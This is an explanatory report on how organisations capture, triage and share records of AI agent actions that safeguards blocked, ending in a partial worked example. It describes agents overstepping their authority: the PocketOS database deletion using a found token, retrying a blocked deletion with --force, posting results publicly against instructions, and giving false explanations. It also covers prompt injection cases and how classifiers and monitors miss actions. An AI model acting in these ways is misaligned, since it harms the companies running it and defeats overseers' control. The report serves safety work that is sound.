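# Redacted incident records and shared learning about AI agent safety failures

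## What a blocked-action record is and why it is worth sharing

A blocked-action record describes something an AI agent tried to do that a safeguard stopped before it took effect. It includes the task, the attempted action, what stopped it, and what the agent did next. A company that runs agents can keep these records for its own engineers. It can also remove names, passwords and other sensitive details and share a shorter version with outsiders, so that others running similar agents can fix the same weakness before it causes them harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have collected reports of close calls for decades, and most of the case for doing the same with AI agents comes from those fields.

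### How a safeguard blocks an action

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop in which the model plans, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and repeats. The model only produces output. The software around it, called the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back. A request to act outside the model, such as by running a command or sending an email, is called a tool call.

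Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on a company's file server. The model's first tool call lists the folders, and its second is a command to delete the largest, which holds old invoices. A company rule forbids deletions in the finance directory without a person's approval, so the harness blocks the command and returns an error to the model. The model then proposes compressing the folder instead.

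The rule is a safeguard, as are permission checks, human approvals, classifiers that score an action for risk, and sandboxes, which are closed-off environments that keep a program from damaging anything outside them. The deletion is a blocked action. The trace is the ordered log of the whole run, from the manager's request through the model's reasoning text to the error and the new proposal.

The rule may also have been wrong. If the invoices were duplicates that the manager was entitled to delete, this was a false block, and readers can learn something about the rule from the record but little about danger.

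### The same kind of action with nothing in the way

In April 2026, no safeguard stopped an AI agent from destroying data at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted them. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

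The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a public post. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Someone had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave full authority over the account, including deletion. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and because it stored the backups in the same volume as the data, they were deleted as well.

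The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted about thirty hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that some clients could barely operate during the outage and that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. Most of the public detail comes from Crane, who was harmed by the incident.

If Railway had refused the call because the token was for domains only, or Cursor had paused for a person's approval, PocketOS would have avoided the outage and still had a record of the attempt. The record would begin with the job and the credential error, then show the search for a token, the file where the agent found it, the deletion command with its target, and the check that blocked it. It would also show whether the agent then stopped and asked, or looked for another token. Anyone who runs a coding agent could learn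 from that record the same lesson about over-powerful tokens that PocketOS learned from being offline for thirty hours.

If the deletion had been blocked, the record would probably not have mentioned that the backups shared a volume with the data. The deletion exposed this, but after a block a reviewer would have had to think to ask about it. The severity of a stopped action is always an estimate of what would have happened, and the estimate can be far too low.

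### Hazards, near misses and incidents

The PocketOS deletion is an incident on anybody's definition. Safety specialists do not agree on what to call the version that a safeguard stops.

Wei and Heim (2026) compare reporting systems in nine American industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They define an incident as any event that caused harm or could have caused it, which includes near misses, where harm was possible but did not occur. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to an event once the system is in use, such as a token with too much authority left in a file. They offer this as a working definition and note that the field had reached no consensus by July 2025.

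The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs a public monitor of AI events, counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred. The monitor's entry on the PocketOS case, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, includes an explanation marked "AI generated", which says the case is an "incident" because the harm was realised and not only potential. By that test, a refused deletion is a hazard at most. Wei and Heim would count it as an incident and the OECD would not, and this difference in definition can explain why two sources give different totals.

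Medicine distinguishes near misses from "no harm events". *Incident Reporting*, Wald and Shojania's chapter in an American review of patient safety, describes a patient with a known penicillin allergy. If someone intercepts an order for penicillin before the patient gets it, that is a near miss. If the patient receives a similar drug and happens not to react, that is a no harm event, because only luck prevented the injury. A blocked action is a near miss by this definition, and it is evidence of both a danger and a defence that worked.

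For agents, the most practical usage distinguishes a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not, from an incident, in which the agent caused harm or actually overstepped its authorisation.

### The argument for near-miss reporting

The argument for studying near misses is that they happen more often than harms, have the same causes, and are easier to discuss because nobody has been injured. If all three claims hold, an organisation can learn from many near misses what it would otherwise have to learn from a serious harm.

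Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events, but the evidence behind it is weak. They took it from the review that contains Wald and Shojania's chapter, where the wording is "3 to 300 times" and the count combines near misses and no-harm events. The chapter cites a 1998 paper by Battles and colleagues and Barach and Small's *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, a 2000 review of reporting systems outside medicine. Barach and Small state the range in half a sentence, without a calculation, and cite three earlier works, including the Battles paper. A hundredfold range establishes little beyond "more often", and the figure had lost its lower bound by the time it reached the literature on AI.

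Wei and Heim's other figure comes from a study of incident reports on MRI scans at a large academic medical centre. They report that 82% of events caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and under 1% caused major harm. Applied Radiology's *Improving quality*, a summary of the same study, reports no harm in three-quarters of events and minor harm in a quarter, plus eight cases of major harm and two deaths. On either account, harmless events outnumber harmful ones by only three or four to one, close to the bottom of the range. If only major harm is counted, Wei and Heim's percentages give more than eighty to one, so the ratio depends heavily on how harm is defined.

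It also depends on who reports. PSNet's *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI* (2016), a US government digest of that study, warns that voluntary systems are known to miss events. The proportions are reversed in *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, which covers 7,287 reports, 75% of them about injuries to patients and 25% about near misses. Wald and Shojania describe two schemes that differ even more. An American hospital accreditor's database held 1,152 events after six years, of which 76% were deaths and none were near misses. Among the first 2,000 reports to an Australian scheme for anaesthetists, 2% were deaths. The schemes differed because the accreditor collected serious events, while the Australians asked for near misses as well.

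In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed a more famous ratio for industrial safety, with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. Many safety managers took this for a law and concluded that cutting small events would cut large ones in proportion. Later safety specialists disputed both the numbers and the conclusion. Wei and Heim repeat a milder form of the idea when they write that reducing near misses can also reduce harm events, but they apply it to AI only if similar proportions hold there. There is no good reason to expect any particular proportion, because when an engineer tightens a rule, the number of blocked actions will rise even if the agent has not changed.

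The claim about shared causes matters more, because even a large number of near misses is useless for preventing harms that have different causes. Barach and Small make a strong version of this claim, that the same patterns of causes precede both near misses and harms, and the outcome depends only on whether a recovery occurs. This is often right for a single event. The real PocketOS deletion and the imagined block are identical up to the confirmation prompt that stops the imagined one. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) adds that a near miss also shows what made the recovery work. A report of a completed disaster shows much less about that.

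The claim is weaker for whole collections of events. In *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, mix-ups of patient, study or procedure were the largest group among both near misses (35%) and injuries (28.9%). But problems with data flow and data management made up 30% of near misses and only 15% of injuries, while medication and contrast agents accounted for 17% of injuries and were not listed among the reasons for near misses. These are rough categories, not root causes, but a hospital that studied only its near misses would have spent a lot of effort on data systems and not enough on medication and contrast agents.

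Such a gap is likely because an event becomes a near miss only if something catches it, so any collection of near misses leans towards errors that are easy to catch. The bias is complete in a log of blocked actions, which contains only calls that some safeguard recognised. The PocketOS deletion would have left no entry in such a log, because nothing was checking for it. Frequent small blocks and rare large failures may come from different weaknesses, and an organisation that assumes a long list of blocks shows all its risks will overlook the places where it has no safeguard.

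The claim that blocked actions are easier to report is better supported. Wald and Shojania report that near misses provoke less guilt, carry little legal risk, and are less subject to hindsight bias, which makes bad outcomes look obvious in retrospect. With AI agents, a harness can also log the blocked call automatically, so the first record does not depend on a frightened employee coming forward. Companies may still be reluctant to share that record. Wei and Heim expect competition between AI developers to discourage voluntary reports, and an account of a blocked action describes the company's own systems and defences, so publishing it carries some risk, though less than admitting a breach.

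Even if all three claims held, reporting might not make anyone safer. Wald and Shojania found no study that had established an effect of incident reporting on patient safety, and they doubted that robust data ever would, though they accepted that reporting had helped other high-risk industries. They describe the aim of such reporting as qualitative, and blocked-action records are also easier to defend on that basis. One well-described attempt can reveal a route to harm that nobody had considered, whatever the true ratio is.

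### Why public sources miss blocked actions

Public sources describe very few stopped actions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent-related events from incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, the press, courts and regulators. In 92 of these records, something went wrong without an attacker, as at PocketOS, and 87 of those 92 involved real harm. If near misses are in fact more common than harms, the public record shows the reverse.

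The registry contains many events without harm, but most are researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports. Only five of these 285 records involve a real victim. Records of a safeguard stopping something an agent tried during ordinary work are scarce. Kumar and colleagues write that "controls that hold are seldom reported", and 390 of their records rest on sources that don't describe how the safeguards performed. They warn against inferring failure rates from such a collection, and the warning applies equally to safeguards' success rates.

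Public channels miss these events for different reasons. Journalists write when customers have lost something. Security advisories describe a flaw and, usually, its fix, but an agent's misuse of access often involves neither. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that agent failures are often behavioural, with no patch to issue and no vulnerability number to assign, and that an agent that "probes a boundary and fails never gets published". "Never" is a little strong, since a handful of harmless failures did reach the registry. But a company has little reason to volunteer the story, because its customers will first ask why the agent tried.

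Turning a block into a published lesson therefore takes deliberate work. Someone at the organisation has to pick out the blocks worth recording from a log that also contains false alarms. They save the full trace and its context in an access-restricted evidence file before anyone edits it. They then redact the copy to be shared, removing personal data, secrets and identifying details, and decide how much operational detail to release, since describing a safeguard can help someone get round it. The organisation chooses who will receive the report and on what legal terms. The recipient moderates the report, reviewing it before publication, and engineers use what they read to create a new rule, add a test or narrow a permission.

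## Choosing which blocked actions to record

Agents at a busy company can have thousands of actions blocked each month, and an outsider would learn nothing from most of them. Whoever chooses what to record needs to know which safeguard stopped the action, because each kind of safeguard detects different things, and needs a way to find the few serious attempts among the false alarms.

### Where blocks arise

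According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has several safeguards that apply in sequence. The harness first compares each tool call with rules written by a user or administrator. It then allows read-only actions and most edits in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a second model that checks whether the action fits what the user asked for. Once a command runs, a sandbox may limit what it can reach, and the system it contacts may still reject it.

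A fixed deny rule blocks anything that matches a pattern, such as a type of command or a web address. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes sample settings that stop Codex, the company's coding agent, from contacting a public text-sharing site. These blocks are easy to interpret because somebody had already decided that the action was unacceptable, but for the same reason they rarely reveal anything new. A rule also matches a command as written, so the same action in another form may go unrecorded.

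A refused permission prompt records the judgement of a person who usually knows what the task was, but people refuse few prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97%. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one prompt in which a clearly dangerous command had replaced the real one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own code, so developers with something to lose may refuse more of them. Even so, a log of human refusals will be least complete for long sessions.

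People also say no for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorts 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting an agent is not quite the same as refusing a prompt, however.

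Classifiers can catch actions that no rule anticipated. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. A rule against deleting jobs would not have helped, because the task was to delete the right one. Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier's response is unreadable, and it leaves that block off the list of recent blocks that the user can review. These blocks should be counted separately, because they involve no judgement of the action and are not evidence about the agent.

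Sandboxes and network controls limit what a program can access, regardless of why it wants access. A denial is good evidence that the agent tried to access something outside its permitted area, but the attempt may not be important. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the requests that cross Codex's sandbox boundary as often mundane network calls or simple scripts. A denial may include a file path or an address but no indication of why the agent wanted it. Damage done inside the boundary, with permitted files or through an approved website, produces no denial. Isolation can also prevent a company's other tools from monitoring the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that security software on a user's computer could not see inside the virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork, its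 agent for office work.

Finally, the target system may refuse. A code host may reject changes to a protected main branch, and Railway could have rejected the PocketOS token. These refusals matter because every safeguard on the agent's side has already let the action through. They are also easy to overlook. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, a call that the harness rejects produces a decision event but no result event in Claude Code's logs. The harness has already run a call that the target refuses, so that call should appear as an ordinary result marked as a failure. A search has to cover both rejections and failed results, or it will miss some blocked actions.

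### Why most blocks are not lessons

In this invented example, a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls in a month. Of these, 200 are out of scope, meaning they go beyond what the user authorised. A safeguard stops 80% of the 200 and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest.

| | Out of scope | In scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 160 | 4,999 | 5,159 |
| Let through | 40 | 994,801 | 994,841 |
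| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

Only 160 of the 5,159 blocks, roughly 3%, stopped out-of-scope calls. The safeguard correctly allows 99.5% of in-scope calls, but out-of-scope calls are so rare that false blocks still far outnumber correct ones. Catching all 200 out-of-scope calls would raise the share of correct blocks only to just under 4%, while cutting the false-block rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise it to 24%. A log of blocks also omits the 40 out-of-scope calls that got through.

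The assumed false-block rate is realistic for at least one product. Anthropic measured 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. OpenAI's rate may be much lower. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions crossed the sandbox boundary and an automatic reviewer denied seven. Even if all seven denials were mistakes, the false-block rate would be 0.07% of all actions.

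It is much harder to find out how often agents go out of scope. The nearest published figure is that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls on Anthropic's public interface appeared irreversible. But Anthropic counts sending an email to a customer as irreversible, so most of these calls were presumably authorised. Claude made the classifications, and the researchers could not check the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules.

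A raw count of blocks therefore shows very little. Anthropic says that about 10% of agent sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a classifier denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". That may be true, but with the invented numbers above, nearly all of those denials would be false positives.

### A triage procedure

One person reading all 5,159 blocks at two minutes each would need more than four working weeks. The procedure below reduces the number of blocks to read while keeping the 160.

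The reviewer first merges retries. An agent that is blocked usually tries something else, and Claude Code allows this until the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in the session. One attempt can therefore leave several entries. Claude Code gives all events that follow a given user prompt the same identifier, so related entries are easy to find, but a long task can contain two unrelated attempts under one prompt. Entries belong together if the agent was trying to achieve the same result. The merged entry should keep the number of tries, because an agent that tries five ways to reach the same file is a different problem from one that stops at the first refusal.

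The reviewer should also read what the agent did before and after the blocked action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods, warns that a sequence of steps can lead to something nobody would approve even when each step looks acceptable.

The reviewer then needs to sort the merged attempts by cause, and it helps to ask the questions in a fixed order. If the action was permitted and harmless, it was a false block. If not, and the user asked for it, the cause is user error or, occasionally, misuse. If the user did not ask for it, the reviewer checks whether the agent was following instructions in something it read, such as text planted in a web page. If so, the attempt was attacker-triggered, which is usually called prompt injection. Otherwise, it was unprompted overreach.

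Anthropic divides overreach further. An overeager agent understands the goal but exceeds its authority to reach it, such as by using a password it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, such as deleting a shared resource that it took for a test copy. Anthropic also lists the possibility that a model is pursuing its own goal, but says it does not currently see this in practice. The type of overreach is worth recording where the trace supports it, because clearer labels on shared resources would help prevent honest mistakes but do little to stop an agent from using a password it found.

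Reviewers will put some cases in the wrong group. In February 2026, during an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. If a network control had blocked the transfer, the trace would have shown a user asking for it, and a reviewer would have filed it under user error until someone asked the employee where the prompt came from. The cause matters for finding a fix, but whether to report an event need not depend on it. Draft rules for SAFE, a proposed industry exchange for agent incidents, would require members to report certain near misses regardless of intent, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

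The real attempts now get two scores. One is potential severity, the harm that would have followed if nothing had stopped the action. Anthropic has a usable scale for this from its study of sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action on the user's own workspace, 7 means damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company. Anthropic also scored, on a separate scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Using a model as the grader, it found that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier involved harm of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested.

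Blocked actions are harder to score because there is no damage to inspect, and guesses can be far off, as the PocketOS backups showed. It is safer to score the worst plausible outcome and record what nobody checked.

The other score is novelty. An attempt is new if no rule, test or earlier record covers it. A severe attempt should get a full record even if it is familiar, and a new one should get a record even if it would have done little harm, because the same method may cause more harm next time.

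The remaining blocked actions are routine, and the reviewer samples them at random. A random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given type that makes up 1% of these actions (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Drawing a separate sample for each kind of safeguard is better, because otherwise nearly all the examples will come from the rule that blocks the most actions. If the sample includes serious attempts, the earlier sorting is discarding too much.

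Random sampling also corrects for people noticing some kinds of incident more than others. *170 Incidents Later*, an April 2026 blog post by an AI agent that works on open-source software, analyses the project's log of 170 harm incidents, which includes social media posts that a quality check rejected before they went out. Erik, the human who oversees the agent, flagged 73% of the 15 infrastructure failures but only 13% of the 154 incidents attributed to the model's behaviour. This is one small project, and the agent assigned the severity scores itself, but the pattern is plausible because a service outage is easier to notice than a slightly inappropriate message.

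The organisation should count every blocked action, including those it discards. It should also record the number of runs and tool calls, how many calls each safeguard checked, and the date of every change to a safeguard. Without these figures, it can't tell whether a rise in recorded incidents comes from more unsafe behaviour, heavier use or better detection. The open-source project logged 29 incidents in February 2026, 51 in March and 62 in the first 19 days of April, and its agent attributes most of the rise to a new detector.

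Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Gomes and McPeak work at Cursor, whose coding tool was involved in the PocketOS deletion. Their *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. The figure in OpenAI's snapshot is about 1%. These figures don't show that either company's agent is safer, because the two products may send quite different actions for review.

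### Why some false blocks deserve a record

A few false blocks are worth keeping after the reviewer has identified them, mainly because they can help predict where people will switch the safeguard off. For this reason, a false block that a hundred developers hit every day is a security problem, even though each instance is harmless. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users moved to a mode with no enforced limits or wrote very broad exceptions. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

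False blocks can also expose a badly written policy. Gomes and McPeak ran the same test cases repeatedly and looked for unstable verdicts. If the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four, the policy or the prompt was usually underspecified. A single false block would look like chance, but a record of the exact action lets an engineer run it again and see whether the verdict changes.

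Repeated blocks are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic tells users in its documentation that these usually mean the classifier lacks context about their infrastructure, and asks them to report false positives. Its engineers also describe the limit on repeated blocks as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps trying blocked actions. Either explanation can be true, so an organisation that always assumes the classifier lacked context will eventually discard records of an agent that was compromised or overeager.

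One or two well-documented examples per rule are enough, plus the total. Recording all 4,999 would bury the real attempts again.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose about their own logs

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour. According to its post on auto mode, past entries describe agents deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to alter a production database. The post adapts five examples from the log, each only a few sentences long. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did.

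To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate may be higher than 17% because the collection excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and because Anthropic tuned part of the classifier on the same cases. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", and it deserves credit for publishing a result from real sessions alongside the lower miss rate of 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

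Anthropic's August 2026 post comes closer to near-miss reporting. It describes three actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. In one session, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have taken down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. After each block, Claude found a safer route or checked with the user. Anthropic selected these examples for a product announcement, so they show only successes, but each describes the attempt, the block and what followed in a couple of sentences, and another company could check its own permissions against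 them.

OpenAI logs users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network blocks from Codex. When security software raises an alert about something Codex did, an AI triage agent reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security team, which separates expected behaviour and benign mistakes from activity that needs escalation. This is a sensible way to handle the volume, but OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts there are or how often the triage agent is wrong. If the triage agent misjudges the same things as the coding agent, the security team may never learn of them.

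OpenAI's July 2026 post describes more serious events. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught, during limited, monitored use inside the company. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but it also posted them to a public GitHub repository. In another, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model kept trying. Under this report's terms, the GitHub post is an incident because it went through, and the scanner's intervention is a block.

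OpenAI then built a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. The user reviews the pause and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier runs. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions but gives no figure. Neither company says in these accounts how many real blocks there were in total or how many of them a person reviewed, so an outsider cannot calculate how often either company's agents overreach.

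OpenAI rated every action that the new safeguards missed in the replay as low severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its pod, and it failed only because it happened to time out. The rating is fair if nothing else of value was running there, but a reviewer scoring potential harm would need to find out what those processes were before calling the severity low.

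## Capturing the evidence before anything is removed

Once a reviewer picks a blocked action to record, the organisation needs a complete evidence file before anyone starts writing the shared report, which is a shorter version for outside readers.

### Why one document is not enough

An investigator needs the exact command, the account, the access token and the text the agent read. Outsiders should see very little of that. If a company edits its only copy, nobody can check the report afterwards. For example, if an editor replaces two access tokens with the word "token", even the company can no longer tell whether the agent used the same one twice.

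*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends the same division. Reports would contain redacted logs, or only the harmless parts relevant to the event. Developers and deployers, the companies that build and run agents, would keep complete records and show them to investigators on request.

The EchoLeak case shows what readers lose when they have only the public version. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious email and the outgoing data, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two failures probably need different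 fixes. To find out which occurred, they would want the activity logs and the model's reasoning text, and they would need Microsoft's change logs to judge whether the patch was adequate.

### Matching information to causes

Ezell and colleagues adapt their method from accident investigation, where analysts trace an event back through a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness ("scaffolding" in the paper). Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access or a web page with planted text. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly or carries out an action incorrectly. The cognitive labels describe visible flaws in the agent's output and do not assume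 a human-like mind. The cognitive error comes last in the chain, and system and contextual factors make it more likely.

The information they want also comes in three kinds:

- **Activity logs** hold the inputs and outputs of every component, including any filters and classifiers.
- **System documentation and access** covers versions, settings and change logs, and in severe cases access to the model itself so that investigators can rerun the event.
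- **Tool information** covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and its state before and after.

Each kind of evidence helps test different causes. A user's prompt is evidence about context, and a change log is evidence about the system. Reasoning text, the agent's actions and timestamps can be relevant to all three kinds of cause. A company that saves only the conversation cannot tell whether a recent software update made its agent more reckless.

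Ezell and colleagues focus mainly on events that cause harm, but say their framework also suits hazards, so it can cover blocked actions. They apply it to only one case, EchoLeak, and had to do so without the information they recommend collecting. The framework is a sensible guide to what to save, but nobody has shown that investigators who use it find the right cause.

### What to add for agents

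*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer list of fields to record for attacks on agents. Two of the 25 authors edited the paper, and the other 23 contributed expertise from universities and industry. The paper does not explain how the editors chose these experts or settled disagreements, and it warns that authorship does not imply endorsement of every section. The group calls the list preliminary and did not try it on real incidents, so it is best used as a checklist from knowledgeable people. They wrote it for security incidents but suggest that the fields describing the agent could also serve for safety incidents.

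The basic field is the trajectory, meaning the course of the run that a trace records. Several machines may have recorded parts of it, and their clocks can differ, so each event needs a sequence number as well as a time. For agents that control a screen, a raw log may contain only the position of a click, so the file should also identify what was clicked, such as an "approve" button.

Memory needs its own field because many agents keep notes between sessions. Someone may have planted a false note weeks before the agent acted on it, and the trace of the final run would not show who wrote the note. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording all reads and writes. The file needs a full copy of anything the agent can rewrite, but a version number is enough for versioned data that the agent cannot change.

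Two of their comparisons are especially useful for blocked actions. The first is between the autonomy the designers intended and the autonomy the agent actually had. Knowing that a product can ask for approval before every deletion doesn't help an investigator much if the user had switched the prompts off. The second is between the tools the agent could have used and the ones it did use. They compare this to Android apps, which often request more permissions than they need. The company can probably remove any permission that the agent had but never used for its work.

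The file should also identify who started the task, whose account the agent used, and any other agents that passed the task on. In Claude Code, an agent can hand work to a subagent, whose log then shows the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be. Anthropic points out that the task therefore looks fully authorised from inside the subagent. A reviewer with only that log could wrongly record the first agent's overreach as user error.

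Finally, the file needs the trust boundaries, meaning which people and systems the agent was supposed to obey. Without them, a reviewer can't tell a legitimate instruction from a planted one.

### What a block needs in particular

The most important field in the record of a blocked action is the exact call the agent proposed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log format that records the action a model proposed separately from the action that ran. When an action is blocked, nothing runs, so the proposed action is the only evidence of what the agent was about to do.

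Ordinary logs may not show what a blocked tool call was trying to do. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for its office agent Cowork, explains that exported events contain only metadata unless an administrator turns on content capture. Even then, the documentation lists a tool's arguments under the event for a completed call, and the export cuts off individual strings after 512 characters. The event for a permission decision has fields for the tool's name, the decision and its source, but none for the arguments. A company that relies on this export could know that a safeguard refused a database command without knowing which database the agent was trying to delete. The company should test its logging with a harmless blocked call before it needs the evidence.

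The file should identify the safeguard and the version of the rule in force, because an engineer may change the rule the next day. If a person refused the call, Bindschaedler and colleagues would record who it was and the prompt they saw. The prompt matters because someone who saw a shortened command made a different judgement from someone who saw all of it.

The file should include the message the agent received after a block, because its next actions are easy to misread without it. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. An agent that then stops may be following that instruction, and might have kept trying if it had received only an error. The file should also record whether the agent stopped on its own or the harness shut it down. When Claude Code runs with no user present,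 it ends the process once the agent reaches the limit on blocks.

The file should also label the likely effect of the call as an estimate and state who made the estimate, what they checked, and what they did not check.

### The agent's own explanation

Agents often explain their actions, either in their reasoning text before a call or in reply to a question afterwards. These proposals differ on whether to keep the reasoning. Pustozerova and colleagues would keep all of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can expose private or proprietary information, and a model provider's contract may forbid logging it.

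The agent's written reasoning is worth keeping in the evidence file where the contract allows. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a task before they did it. They also cite evidence that written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer, and that training against suspicious reasoning can lead a model to hide it. Suspicious reasoning is therefore a good lead, but an agent may have misbehaved even if its reasoning looks innocent.

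An agent's explanation can also sway a reviewer. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade it that an action is safe. When Anthropic's engineers left those messages and the tool results in, the classifier did worse on their test set of overreaching actions. People may not have the same weakness, but a reviewer loses little by reading the request and the tool calls before the explanation.

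The factual parts of an agent's explanation are easy to check. If the agent claims that a database is unused, a reviewer can check the database's logs. But a true statement may not be the reason the agent acted. The reviewer can get better evidence of the reason by rerunning the task in a sealed copy of the environment with one thing changed, such as the file that contained the token. The reviewer should run both the original and changed setups several times, because the agent can behave differently each time, and should use the saved model version and settings from the incident.

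### A worked example

In this invented example, an employee at Tarn Ledger, a payroll software company, asks a coding agent to clean up a test environment. The agent tries to delete the production database, the live one that customers depend on. The table summarizes the unredacted evidence file, which would contain the full trace.

| Field | Question | Raw entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time and run | When did it happen? | 14 September 2026, 16:42:07 UTC; run 5521, step 38 |
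| Requester and identity | Who asked, and whose account did the agent use? | Dana Whitlock, dana.whitlock@tarnledger.example; her account; no subagents |
| Request | What did she ask for? | "Clean up the test environment before Friday's demo for Brackley Foods." |
| System | Which software ran? | Coding agent 3.2; model version and settings in trace; harness update on 11 September |
| Autonomy | How freely could the agent act? | Intended: ask before every deletion. Effective: Whitlock had turned prompts off on 2 September |
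| Tools | What could it use, and what did it use? | Available: shell, file search, browser, database client. Used: all except browser |
| Memory | Did earlier sessions play a part? | Read a note from 2 September: "Dana prefers no questions during clean-ups." No writes |
| Trust boundary | Who could instruct the agent? | Whitlock only; reviewer found no instructions in the files it read |
| Lead-up | What happened just before? | Test token had expired; agent searched for another and found one in /home/dwhitlock/old/restore.env |
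| Credential | What did the token allow? | Full control of every database; company revoked it at 17:20 |
| Exact call | What did the agent try? | dbctl delete payroll-prod-eu --token tl-9f27-restore |
| Safeguard | What stopped it? | Harness rule DB-07, version 12: no deletion of production databases |
| Message returned | What did the agent receive? | "DB-07: cannot delete a production database." |
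| Next actions | What did it do after the block? | 16:42:19: same call with --force, which DB-07 also stopped. 16:42:50: asked Whitlock |
| Agent's explanation (claim) | What reason did it give? | "payroll-prod-eu looks like an unused copy from an earlier demo." False: 41,000 queries in the previous hour |
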